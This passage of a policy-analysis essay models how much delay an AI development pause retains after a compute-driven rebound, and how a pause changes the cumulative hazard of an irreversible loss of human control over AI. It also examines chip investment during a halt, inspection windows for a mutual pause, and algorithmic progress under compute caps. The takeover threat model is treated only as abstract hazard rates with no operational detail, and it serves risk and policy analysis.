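During a pause, $x$ falls to zero and capability stays constant, while compute $K$ keeps growing. After the pause, $x$ returns to its old value. The date matters in this model only because compute grows over time.

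### The research a pause forgoes

One unit of research is what a developer can do in the first month. The rate starts at 1 unit a month and reaches 2 after a year and 2.83 after 18 months. The takeoff period takes about 31.7 units in total.

If developers pause for the first twelve months, they miss 17.3 of those units and are still that far short at month 18, when they would otherwise have finished. By then they can do 2.83 units a month, and that rate is still rising, so they make up the missing research in 5.2 months instead of twelve. All the catch-up in the model comes from doing the missed work at this faster rate.

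For the general case, let the pause start at date $z$, when capability is $F_*$, and last $\delta$ months. Write $t_0(F)$ for the date at which capability reaches $F$ without a pause and $t_p(F)$ for the date with one. Dividing the law for $\dot{F}$ by $\phi(F)$ and adding up from the start of the pause gives, for the no-pause path,

$$\int_{F_*}^{F}\frac{dv}{\phi(v)} = \frac{(xK_0)^{\varepsilon}}{\gamma}\left[e^{\gamma t_0(F)} - e^{\gamma z}\right].$$

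The left side is the amount of research that lies between $F_*$ and $F$ (the $v$ just stands for the capability levels in between). A pause doesn't change that amount. It only means that developers begin the work at $z+\delta$ instead of $z$, so

$$\int_{F_*}^{F}\frac{dv}{\phi(v)} = \frac{(xK_0)^{\varepsilon}}{\gamma}\left[e^{\gamma t_p(F)} - e^{\gamma (z+\delta)}\right].$$

Setting the two right sides equal gives Gan's result:

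$$e^{\gamma t_p(F)} - e^{\gamma t_0(F)} = C.$$

Here $C$, which equals $e^{\gamma z}(e^{\gamma\delta} - 1)$, measures the forgone research. Dividing it by $\gamma$ gives the units used above, so the pause at the start has $C = 1$ and forgoes 17.3 units. The retained delay at a milestone is the difference between the two dates:

$$t_p - t_0 = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left(1 + C e^{-\gamma t_0}\right).$$

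The delay is exactly $\delta$ for a milestone due just as the pause begins, where $t_0 = z$. It shrinks towards zero for later milestones, without reaching it, because $e^{-\gamma t_0}$ gets smaller. Substituting for $C$ shows that the delay depends only on the length of the pause, how long after the start of the pause the milestone was due, and $\gamma$.

The function $\phi$ affects the delay only through the dates when milestones would have arrived without a pause. Gan's model includes the feedback in which each generation of models helps to build the next, which is the basis for the argument that a pause does lasting damage. In the model, a pause holds this feedback at one level, and when research resumes, the feedback continues from that level with more compute.

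### Why the catch-up fades

At any capability level above $F_*$, developers move faster after a pause than they would have at the same level without one. The ratio of the two speeds is $1 + Ce^{-\gamma t_0}$, which equals $e^{\gamma\delta}$ when development resumes, or 2 for a twelve-month pause. The table applies the formulas to a pause over the first twelve months of Gan's scenario.

| Due without a pause (month) | Arrives (month) | Retained delay (months) | Speed compared with no pause |
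|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2.00 times |
| 6 | 15.3 | 9.3 | 1.71 times |
| 12 | 19.0 | 7.0 | 1.50 times |
| 18 | 23.2 | 5.2 | 1.35 times |

The last two columns are linked because the speed-up is always $e^{\gamma}$ raised to the power of the retained delay. A developer that reaches a given level seven months late progresses faster from there because it has had seven more months of compute growth than on the old schedule. This speed-up shrinks as the developer catches up, so each remaining month of delay takes longer to remove.

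The calendar-time model has no such slowing effect. To return fully to the old curve in the accumulated-inputs model, developers would need something Gan leaves out, such as a store of better methods or a larger share of compute for research than they would have used without the pause.

Still, a partial rebound shortens the final stretch, which many people consider the most dangerous. At full speed, capability covers the upper half of its range in the last 2.9 months. After a twelve-month pause at the start, the formula gives 2.1 months, which leaves about three and a half weeks less for preparation during that stretch. If the same pause began at month 16 instead, inside the final stretch, developers would spend almost 14 months there.

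### How the delay varies

The next table gives the delay at the end of the takeoff period under different assumptions. All figures are calculated from the formula, with a 12-month pause and an 18-month takeoff period.

| Case | Delay at the end (months) | Share of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar-time model, pause at the start | 0 | 0% |
| Research capacity doubles yearly, pause at the start | 5.2 | 44% |
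| Research capacity doubles every two years, pause at the start | 7.6 | 64% |
| Compute grows at half its usual rate during a pause at the start | 8.4 | 70% |
| Research capacity doubles yearly, pause at month 12 | 9.3 | 77% |
| Compute is frozen during the pause | 12 | 100% |

A later pause delays the end more because developers have less time left in which to recover. It also forgoes more research. The year from month 12 to month 24 is worth 34.6 units, twice as much as the first year. (The calendar-time model would leave six months here, because the end was due during the pause.)

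When compute grows at half its usual rate during a one-year pause, the delay has two parts. Developers miss six months of compute growth, which delays every later milestone by six months. The other six months act like a six-month pause with normal compute growth, which leaves 2.4 months of delay at the end. If compute freezes completely during the pause and then grows at its old rate, developers repeat the old path a year later.

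Research capacity could grow more slowly for either of two reasons. Compute might double once a year instead of twice, or it might keep doubling every six months while the pace of research responds more weakly to it, with $\varepsilon$ at 1/4. In both cases the delay is 7.6 months. If the pace instead rose in full proportion to compute, with $\varepsilon$ at 1, the delay would fall to 2.8 months. So two people who agree about future chip supply can disagree by a factor of nearly three about how much delay survives. *Agreements Have a Clock*, which uses the same model, lists $\varepsilon$ as an assumption, not as one of the parameters Gan fitted.

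The length of the takeoff period matters about as much. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this period have medians of 9 to 18 months, with a one-in-ten chance of 3.6 years or longer even in the fastest forecast. A year's pause at the start of a nine-month takeoff would leave 8.1 months of delay at the end, but the same pause at the start of a 36-month takeoff, Gan's slow case, would leave only 2.0 months. A faster takeoff preserves more of the delay because the extra compute has less time to reduce it.

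Longer pauses also leave a larger share of their length as lasting delay. In the 18-month scenario, 39 percent of a six-month pause at the start remains as delay at the end, compared with 52 percent of a two-year pause and 72 percent of a five-year pause. Developers can never recover more than 18 months, because the takeoff period would have lasted only that long without a pause.

These results assume that developers put half of their compute into research as soon as the pause ends and that the extra chips are useful immediately. The serial steps discussed earlier would preserve more of the delay, and the formula's error grows with the length of the pause. After five years of doubling every six months, developers would have about a thousand times as much compute, and the formula implies they would get through the whole takeoff period in a month. That is hard to believe if any of the work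 requires waiting for a long training run.

Unlike a pause, a slowdown delays later milestones more than early ones. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that halving the share of compute for research throughout the takeoff period moves its end from month 18 to month 22.1. Early milestones arrive almost on time, and the delay grows towards a limit of six months as capability rises. A year's pause at the start delays the end by about a month more than the slowdown does, but it mostly delays the earliest and weakest systems. The slowdown is therefore better for someone who wants extra time near dangerous capability.

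### What faster progress does to risk

In Gan's model, the rebound can make a pause safer, for reasons that depend on what kind of danger AI poses. People who worry about overhang, by contrast, expect the rebound to be dangerous.

Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI and measures the danger as a *hazard*, the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. The scenario starts from a 75 percent probability at full speed, or $H = 1.386$.

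The hazard has two parts. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accrues with every month the model is there. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accrues with every unit of capability gained. If safety researchers learn nothing useful, the hazard at any moment is

$$\lambda = h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F},$$

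where $h$ is state hazard per month and $k$ is step hazard per unit of capability. Going twice as fast doubles the monthly step hazard and halves the number of months, so total step hazard is the same at any speed. Only state hazard depends on how long developers spend at each level.

A pause adds time at the level where developers stop and removes time from every level after that. With no safety learning, the change in cumulative hazard is

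$$\Delta H = \delta\,h(F_*) - \int_{F_*}^{1} q(F)\,h(F)\,t_0'(F)\,dF.$$

The first term is the danger of waiting. In the second term, $t_0'(F)$ is the time developers would have spent per unit of capability without a pause, and $q(F) = C/(C + e^{\gamma t_0(F)})$ is the share of that time they save. For a twelve-month pause at the start, that share is one half just after research resumes and 26 percent at the end.

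In the scenario, waiting for those twelve months adds 0.0282 to cumulative hazard, and the faster crossing afterwards subtracts 0.201. The net effect is the 4.72-point fall mentioned earlier, which takes the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent even though nobody has learned anything about safety.

This happens because state hazard rises steeply during the takeoff period. In the version with no learning, it goes from 0.00235 a month at the start to 0.598 a month at the end, an increase of about 250 times. A year of waiting with the first model is about as dangerous as a day and a half with the last one. Shortening the dangerous part by even a quarter is therefore worth a long wait in the safe part.

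If the pause starts later, the saving stays roughly the same, but developers are waiting with a more dangerous model. For a pause that begins at month 12.8, the break-even date given earlier, the saving equals the risk added by waiting. A pause that begins at month 15 raises the probability by 7.7 points. If state hazard were equally high at every capability level, any pause would add risk because it would lengthen the takeoff period.

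Whether a pause reduces risk also depends on its length. The danger added by waiting grows every month without limit, while the faster crossing can save at most the original total state hazard, about 0.69. In the scenario, a pause at the start would increase overall risk once it lasted about 25 years. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) extends this point to technology as a whole. If the present state of technology carries any constant risk, staying there forever makes catastrophe certain eventually. A later version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero. Neither version rules out a pause of a year or two.

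A slowdown does worse than an early pause on this measure. One of the rules Gan studies holds research at 7.7 percent of compute until the takeoff period ends at month 30. With no safety learning, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because developers spend longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones. The slowdown gives people the most time near dangerous capability, so it also does the most harm if they can't use that time to learn about safety.

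### How much rests on judgment

The scenario's numbers are judgments, and Gan presents them that way. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed and that three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which builds on the same assumptions, Gan (2026) calls the results a conditional scenario, not estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

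Some of these choices matter less than they seem to. Gan cites other forecasters who put the risk at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If the probability at full speed were 25 percent and nothing else changed, the same early pause would lower it by about 2.7 points. The break-even date would still be month 12.8, because both terms shrink in the same proportion. With a 36-month takeoff period, the early pause lowers the probability by 2.3 points, and pauses help if they start before month 30.

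What safety researchers learn matters far more than catch-up does. A twelve-month pause from month 1.5, in which developers move their research compute to safety work, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.9 points if that work achieves nothing. If, as the scenario assumes, each month of safety research at its usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, the same pause lowers the probability by 55 points, to about 20 percent. But nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan derived the 8.3 percent from another AI Futures Project judgment, that outside risk assessments backed by a government limit would cut the probability from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated that policy as equivalent to a year's pause with no growth in compute.

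### If speed itself is dangerous

The finding that catch-up lowers risk assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so that ten large advances in a month are as dangerous as ten spread over a year. This is reasonable if each new model carries its own fixed chance of disaster, but much less reasonable if people need time after one advance to find out what went wrong before they attempt the next.

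Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for both possibilities by making the monthly hazard proportional to speed raised to a power $\zeta$ (zeta). The hazard per unit of progress is then proportional to speed raised to the power $\zeta - 1$. Faster progress therefore lowers total risk if $\zeta$ is below 1, raises it if $\zeta$ is above 1, and leaves it unchanged if $\zeta$ is 1.

Using their exponent in Gan's scenario shows how much the probability of catastrophe depends on it. The table gives that probability assuming no safety learning, with the step hazard adjusted so that full speed without a pause still carries a 75 percent probability. These figures come from combining the two models and are not in either paper.

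| Value of $\zeta$ | One-year pause at the start | Five-year pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Gan's assumption) | 70% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 94% |
| 2 | 78% | Over 99% |

For a one-year pause, the effect changes sign when $\zeta$ is about 1.6 and is modest on either side of that value. This is somewhat reassuring for supporters of a short pause, since developers resume at only twice their old speed.

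The result for the five-year pause depends entirely on the exponent. Gan's assumption implies that waiting five years and then crossing the whole takeoff period in a month would be considerably safer than crossing it in 18 months, even with no safety progress in the meantime. Few people on either side of the debate would accept that. Forethought argues the opposite about Plan A, that a race after the deal broke down would be "much faster and more dangerous" than if governments had never made the deal. The one-month crossing and the near-certain disasters in the right-hand column are probably unrealistic, but the assumption that speed adds no risk looks weakest where the rebound is largest.

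Compute and algorithms stored up during a long pause are reasons to expect $\zeta$ to exceed 1 afterward. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists a rebound from these inputs among the ways a pause could backfire. Bostrom warns that the world would not have had the chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to living with them. In the extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

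However, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if a government always chooses the best level of safety spending, faster progress can lower risk even when $\zeta$ is somewhat above 1, because greater danger at any moment justifies greater precautions. They admit that this works best for precautions that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and less well for those each laboratory must take separately. The government must also react in time, which would be hard if research resumes at many times its old speed.

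### Resuming without a rebound

Developers with more compute after a pause could choose not to rebound, and instead follow the old path at the old speed using a smaller share of their compute. After a twelve-month pause in Gan's scenario, they would need only 12.5 percent of their compute for research instead of 50 percent. Every later milestone would then arrive exactly twelve months late, and 37.5 percent of their compute would be freed for customers or safety work.

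Whether that is an improvement depends again on how much researchers learn about safety. If they learn nothing, giving up the rebound loses the 0.201 that it saved, and the pause raises the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 points. If they learn at the rate Gan assumes, a year of safety work at the start followed by a return to the old pace lowers the probability to 15 percent, compared with 20 percent for the similar pause that begins at month 1.5 and after which developers resume at full strength. Slower progress after the pause gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive.

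A government that wanted this outcome would have to limit the research share after the pause as well as during it. As compute grew, each developer would have more chips that it could switch from serving customers to research. Inspectors can tell training from inference, according to work that Gan cites, but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research. A developer with 37.5 percent of its compute to spare could label a great deal of work as safety research. Growth in compute also shortens the time a rival would need to catch up under an international pause, so pressure to end the limit would probably rise while it was in force.

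## Whether chips and money keep accumulating during a halt

In Gan's calculation, compute doubles every six months even while research is halted, but buyers might order fewer chips during a halt. The figures for 2026 show how fast chips and spending are growing, and how much of the next few years' growth is already covered by companies' commitments to pay.

### Growth in 2026

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI finds some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The leading labs have grown faster than the industry. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9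 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Its compute grew even faster than its power capacity, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more work per watt.

Gan's six-month doubling time means that compute quadruples each year, which fits OpenAI's recent growth better than growth in the world's chip supply. If compute doubled every nine months instead, and the takeoff period still lasted 18 months without a pause, a one-year pause at the start would leave a delay of 6.7 months at the end, up from 5.2 months with six-month doubling.

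Some of the growth comes from better chips. Since 2023, the computing power that each dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown about 49 percent a year. It doubles every 1.7 years, faster than the 2.5 years Belrose used. The rest of the growth comes from higher spending, which must be rising about 68 percent a year to account for the growth in sales. Chips improve in spurts. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A short halt could therefore coincide with a whole generation's improvement or with hardly any.

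Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. The analyst firm TrendForce forecasts that nine companies, four of them Chinese, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

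Most of the world's AI chips are recent purchases, so the stock would keep growing even if spending fell sharply. The table shows the stock of compute after a halt, with the stock at the start of the halt set to 1. It assumes that sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year, that chips keep improving by 49 percent a year, and that none wear out.

| Spending on AI chips during the halt | Stock after one year | Stock after two years |
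|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 68 percent a year | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Stays flat | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Falls by half at once | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Stops | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If spending halved on the first day of a one-year halt and stayed at that level, the year would still add about six months' worth of normal growth. The two-year figures in the lower rows are probably a little high, because chip makers pay for new designs out of sales.

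### Chips already on order

A short halt would barely affect the chips and buildings that companies have already ordered. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle have signed about $1.3 trillion of data-centre leases that have not yet started, according to *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic alone has committed to pay $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud capacity whether or not it uses it. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so those that open in 2027 are already under construction.

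Later investment depends on what people expect AI to earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic financed a $50 billion building programme, announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion against Anthropic's future payments. The chip maker Broadcom, which profits from the project, promised to cover part of the losses on most of the chip debt if Anthropic defaulted. The largest group of lenders with that protection accepted 5.75 percent interest. Lenders without it, who are also repaid after the others, asked for 8.5 percent.

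A long halt would probably make such loans more expensive and harder to get. Even after lenders agree to a loan, they release the money gradually. Lenders planned to release the money for Anthropic's chips in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrived. The cloud companies have also become more dependent on lenders. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five of them would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

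Orders take so long to turn into working chips that a fall in investment during a halt would have its main effect afterwards. Suppose a data centre takes two years from order to opening, and a one-year halt begins in January 2027. The sites that open in 2027 and 2028 are those ordered in 2025 and 2026. If nobody places an order in 2027, developers would still have plenty of chips when research resumes in January 2028, but they would run short in 2029, when no new sites would open. In Gan's model, the retained delay shrinks with every later milestone, but such a shortage could make it grow again.

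### Why larger steps take longer

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow even without a halt. Investors could in principle pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but the returns are too uncertain and a mistake would cost too much. They are more likely to expand about tenfold at a time, checking the returns from each step before paying for the next. How long a step takes depends on its *lead time*, the time from planning a new model to deploying it. Lead times get longer as a lab needs more compute.

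| A lab's investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 |

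Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. At the growth rate of the time, a lab would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to around 2035. The estimate is loose. In a caveat to the same essay, Epoch considers an increase of four months per step "instead of 8 months", and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

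The record since then is mixed. Lenders financed a much larger investment before seeing Anthropic's returns, although they kept some of the caution that Epoch AI described by paying in stages. Growth in chip sales has not clearly slowed since 2024. But the estimated lead times look about right, since gigawatt sites still take about two years.

A developer coming out of a halt can immediately use the chips that already exist, so lead times matter only if it wants more. Getting ten times as many would require new buildings, power plants and perhaps chip factories, and money can shorten that wait only a little. A halt might also delay the decision to build. Investors who want to see what one expansion earns before funding the next would have to wait, because nobody could sell the models that the last expansion was meant to produce. Where investors have already committed the money, construction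 continues during the halt, and two years is roughly long enough to build a gigawatt site.

### Starting with a much larger run

The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, would need about eight and a half months to complete a training run of $10^{28}$ FLOP, Stein-Perlman's test case for a sudden leap in training. Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 processors. Each H100 does about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and Epoch AI assumes in its essay that a training run uses about 30 percent of that. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough to finish the same run in three and a half months.

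A developer that stopped at the end of 2026 and resumed a year or so later could have access to enough chips in one place for a larger training run. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued through a two-year halt, the largest site could do a training run about eleven times as big in the same amount of time.

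The developer might also give training a larger share of its chips. In 2025, Epoch AI thought that labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two in this way, even if their total compute grew more slowly. A lab that had used a tenth of its chips for its largest run could use half of them after a halt, which would increase the run's compute fivefold without any new chips.

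Several things would make it harder to use these chips for a large training run after the halt. The chips would be serving customers, and a lab that took them back would lose revenue and might break contracts. If the lab had added chips mainly to serve customers, it might have spread them over many sites, since a customer's request needs only a small group of chips while a training run needs a very large group working in step. A smaller practice run, which Stein-Perlman thinks would help, might add a few months.

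The kind of chip matters too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for raw arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The measure for agents also counts memory and the speed of communication between chips. If catch-up depends on AI agents that do research, recent chip growth may help more than the usual figures suggest, but the 2.6-fold figure is probably the better guide if catch-up depends on one very large training run.

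### What the chips do meanwhile

Developers would still have bills to pay during a halt on research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop models and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers. A ban on research would free the capacity that about four-fifths of this money pays for, and the obvious use for it is to serve more customers. Anthropic has to pay for most of the chips anyway, so renting them out at any price that covers electricity and other running costs is better than leaving them idle.

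Demand for AI exceeded supply in 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because Anthropic lacked capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year, and spent $5 billion on short-term compute.

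Using all the research chips to serve customers would be harder. It would give Anthropic about five times its serving capacity. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and if demand kept growing at that pace, it would fill the extra capacity in about seven months. But demand would probably grow more slowly without new models, and Anthropic expects its growth rate to fall, so the company would have to cut prices. Its customers can also leave at short notice. In June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, much less than the payments due over the following year or so.

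During a halt, serving customers would do more to keep existing chips running than to create demand for new ones. A developer with five times the capacity it can sell at current prices has little reason to order more, even if every chip is in use. But it keeps the chips, the sites and the staff who run them, and can switch them back to research when the halt ends. If the halt covered only large training runs, other research would still use much of the capacity, so the glut would be smaller.

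At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring, and that it plans around a weak-demand scenario, near the 10th percentile of growth. A company that plans this way might survive a short halt without cancelling much. A halt of several years would be harder to survive, since revenue could fall well below that scenario while the payments continue.

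### A mutual pause and the time to respond

If chips keep accumulating, an agreement between rivals becomes harder to police. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two countries that both pause capability research, one of them six months behind. A follower that secretly broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. It would need more than six months because it initially gets 81 percent of its progress from methods that spread from the leader, and this help disappears as the gap closes.

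The 12 months is an assumption from the AI Futures Project. That time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding compute. The last column below shows how quickly, on average, Gan finds inspectors would need to catch a cheat to deter cheating.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to reach the frontier | Average time to detection needed (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 |
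| 6 | 10.3 | 27 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 |

Detection can deter cheating even if it takes longer on average than catch-up, because a country doesn't have to be certain of getting caught. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so a government that wanted better odds of catching it in time would need faster detection.

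Inspections that are fast enough in the first month may therefore be too slow in the second year. If inspectors take ten months to uncover cheating that begins at the start of the pause, the leader has two months left to respond. If the cheating begins in month 12, the follower has already passed the frontier by the time inspectors find out. The agreement needs inspections that get faster, a planned restart before the window becomes too short, or a limit on chips. The 12-month window would not shrink if compute stopped growing during the pause.

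Better inspection costs more, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being worth its cost to the countries after 18.9 months. Halving monitoring costs extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling them prevents an agreement from the start. These dates depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain, and Gan says no evidence guides them. The shrinking window is better supported, but how fast it shrinks depends on chip supply. If compute doubles every nine months, the same equations give a follower a window of between seven and eight months at month 24, instead of 5.7.

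More equal rivals have less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied on its own research, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start. Restricting its chips lengthens the window, though less than one might expect. Halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months to the original 12, while halving the rate at which the leader's methods spread adds 2.9. (A research ban that lasted for years would leave fewer new methods to copy, but would not erase those that the follower hadn't yet learned.)

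### How much a lead in compute is worth

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack is much less worried about lost time, arguing that the American lead over China rests mainly on having about nine times as much AI compute, and secondarily on being a few months ahead in research. A leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which almost exactly matches the square-root relation in Gan's model. The United States could give up part of its research lead, then match China's speed with a fraction of its own compute and spend the rest on safety, security and serving users.

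Parrack is writing about pacing, though. In a complete halt, a leader that obeys the rules while its rival cheats gets no benefit from extra chips until it restarts. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the frozen frontier, yet the leader still finishes the takeoff period first, less than four months after it resumes. The two arguments conflict only if a temporary lead is decisive, for example because the follower could use its better models to do lasting damage before the leader catches up. Parrack also warns that any lead is illusory if China can steal the models, so some of the time gained would have to go into security.

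The compute advantage would depend on investment during the halt. If China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year for two years while American spending stayed flat, the ratio would fall from 9 to about 5.5, by the earlier calculation. If American spending halved instead, the ratio would fall to about 3.5, and if a lab's own 3.5-fold advantage shrank in proportion, its research would be only about 1.2 times as fast as its rival's. A halt that frightened American investors but left Chinese spending alone would therefore weaken Parrack's case considerably. If both countries observed the halt and it affected their investment similarly, the ratio would stay roughly the same.

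### Signs that investment is falling

Nobody has yet watched AI investment through a long halt, but several figures would show fairly soon whether it was falling.

| What to watch | Level in 2026 | Sign of falling investment |
|---|---|---|
| Leases signed but not started, at five companies | About $1.3 trillion | The total shrinks as leases start and few new ones replace them |
| Interest on Anthropic's chip debt without Broadcom's guarantee | 8.5 percent | Similar loans cost much more, or find no lenders |
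| Vacant space in the main data-centre markets | 1.4 percent | Vacancy rises because tenants withdraw |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Growth stays low after a new generation of chips arrives |
| Capital spending at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | Over $210 billion a quarter | Spending falls although suppliers deliver on time |

The vacancy figure covers the first half of the year and comes from Vincent (2026), a report in *CBRE* on the property firm's survey. New leases and interest rates should react first, within months. Capital spending would react late because companies would still be paying for what they had ordered before the halt. Strong spending during a twelve-month halt would therefore be weak evidence of what investors expected afterwards. Capital spending can also fall for unrelated reasons. In October, Microsoft cut its planned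 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with capacity.

Orders for chip-making equipment would be a better guide to the long run. Most of this equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a new factory takes four to five years. A chip maker that kept ordering machines and starting factories during a halt would be risking its own money on the expectation that customers will want the chips when the halt ends.

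## Whether ideas keep accumulating and can be used at once

Better methods can shorten the delay from a halt only if researchers find them during the halt and developers can then use them to build stronger models. In the earlier estimate for a three-year ban on large runs, better methods supplied a 43-fold gain and cheaper chips only a 2.3-fold gain, so much of the expected catch-up disappears if either condition fails.

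A ban on the largest training runs would not affect most research compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its 2024 R&D compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The ban would presumably also stop some very large experiments, so its effect on progress depends partly on how many useful discoveries need experiments of that size.

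### Discoveries within a compute cap

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines how much compute it took to discover 36 pretraining techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each technique, it adds up the FLOP used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced the technique, and records how fast the hardware was. The experiments in the transformer paper, for example, took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips.

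The author then asked which techniques researchers could still have developed under various compute caps. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 processors. A quarter of the techniques needed almost no FLOP, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still need a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, which spreads a model across many processors, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

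This is the basis for the paper's conclusion that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among techniques that took a significant amount of compute to discover, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be about $10^{24}$ FLOP, and caps around that level may slow progress, according to the paper. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above the same figure, but their limit applies to a single run, while the catalogue's figures are totals for all the runs in a paper. A project could therefore exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP in total without breaking their rule.

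The catalogue probably understates how much compute discoveries take, since it leaves out failed experiments and the later, larger tests that showed a technique was worth using. It also leaves out whatever the leading labs keep secret. But researchers under a cap would be more careful with their compute than the researchers in the catalogue were. A bigger problem is that the catalogue counts every technique equally. A cap that still allowed half of them to be discovered could slow progress a little or a lot, depending on whether that half included the most valuable ideas or consisted mostly of small refinements.

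### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of individual techniques by training small language models with and without them. Most changes saved less than half the compute. The exception was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, and this switch saved more in larger runs. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

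They estimate by extrapolation that the switch gives a 352-fold saving at about $10^{22}$ FLOP, the size of a typical large run in 2023. A better rule for dividing training compute between model size and data gives another 3.7-fold saving at that scale. All the other techniques they included together give only a 2.6-fold saving. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the gains from 2012 to 2023 that the team could reconstruct.

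*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had concluded that changes in how steeply performance improves with scale were negligible. It fitted statistical models to records of past systems, which differed in many ways at once. Comparing designs side by side is a better test, but Gundlach's largest model had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure is extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of Gundlach's work, found scale-dependence plausible but objected to how far the team had extrapolated.

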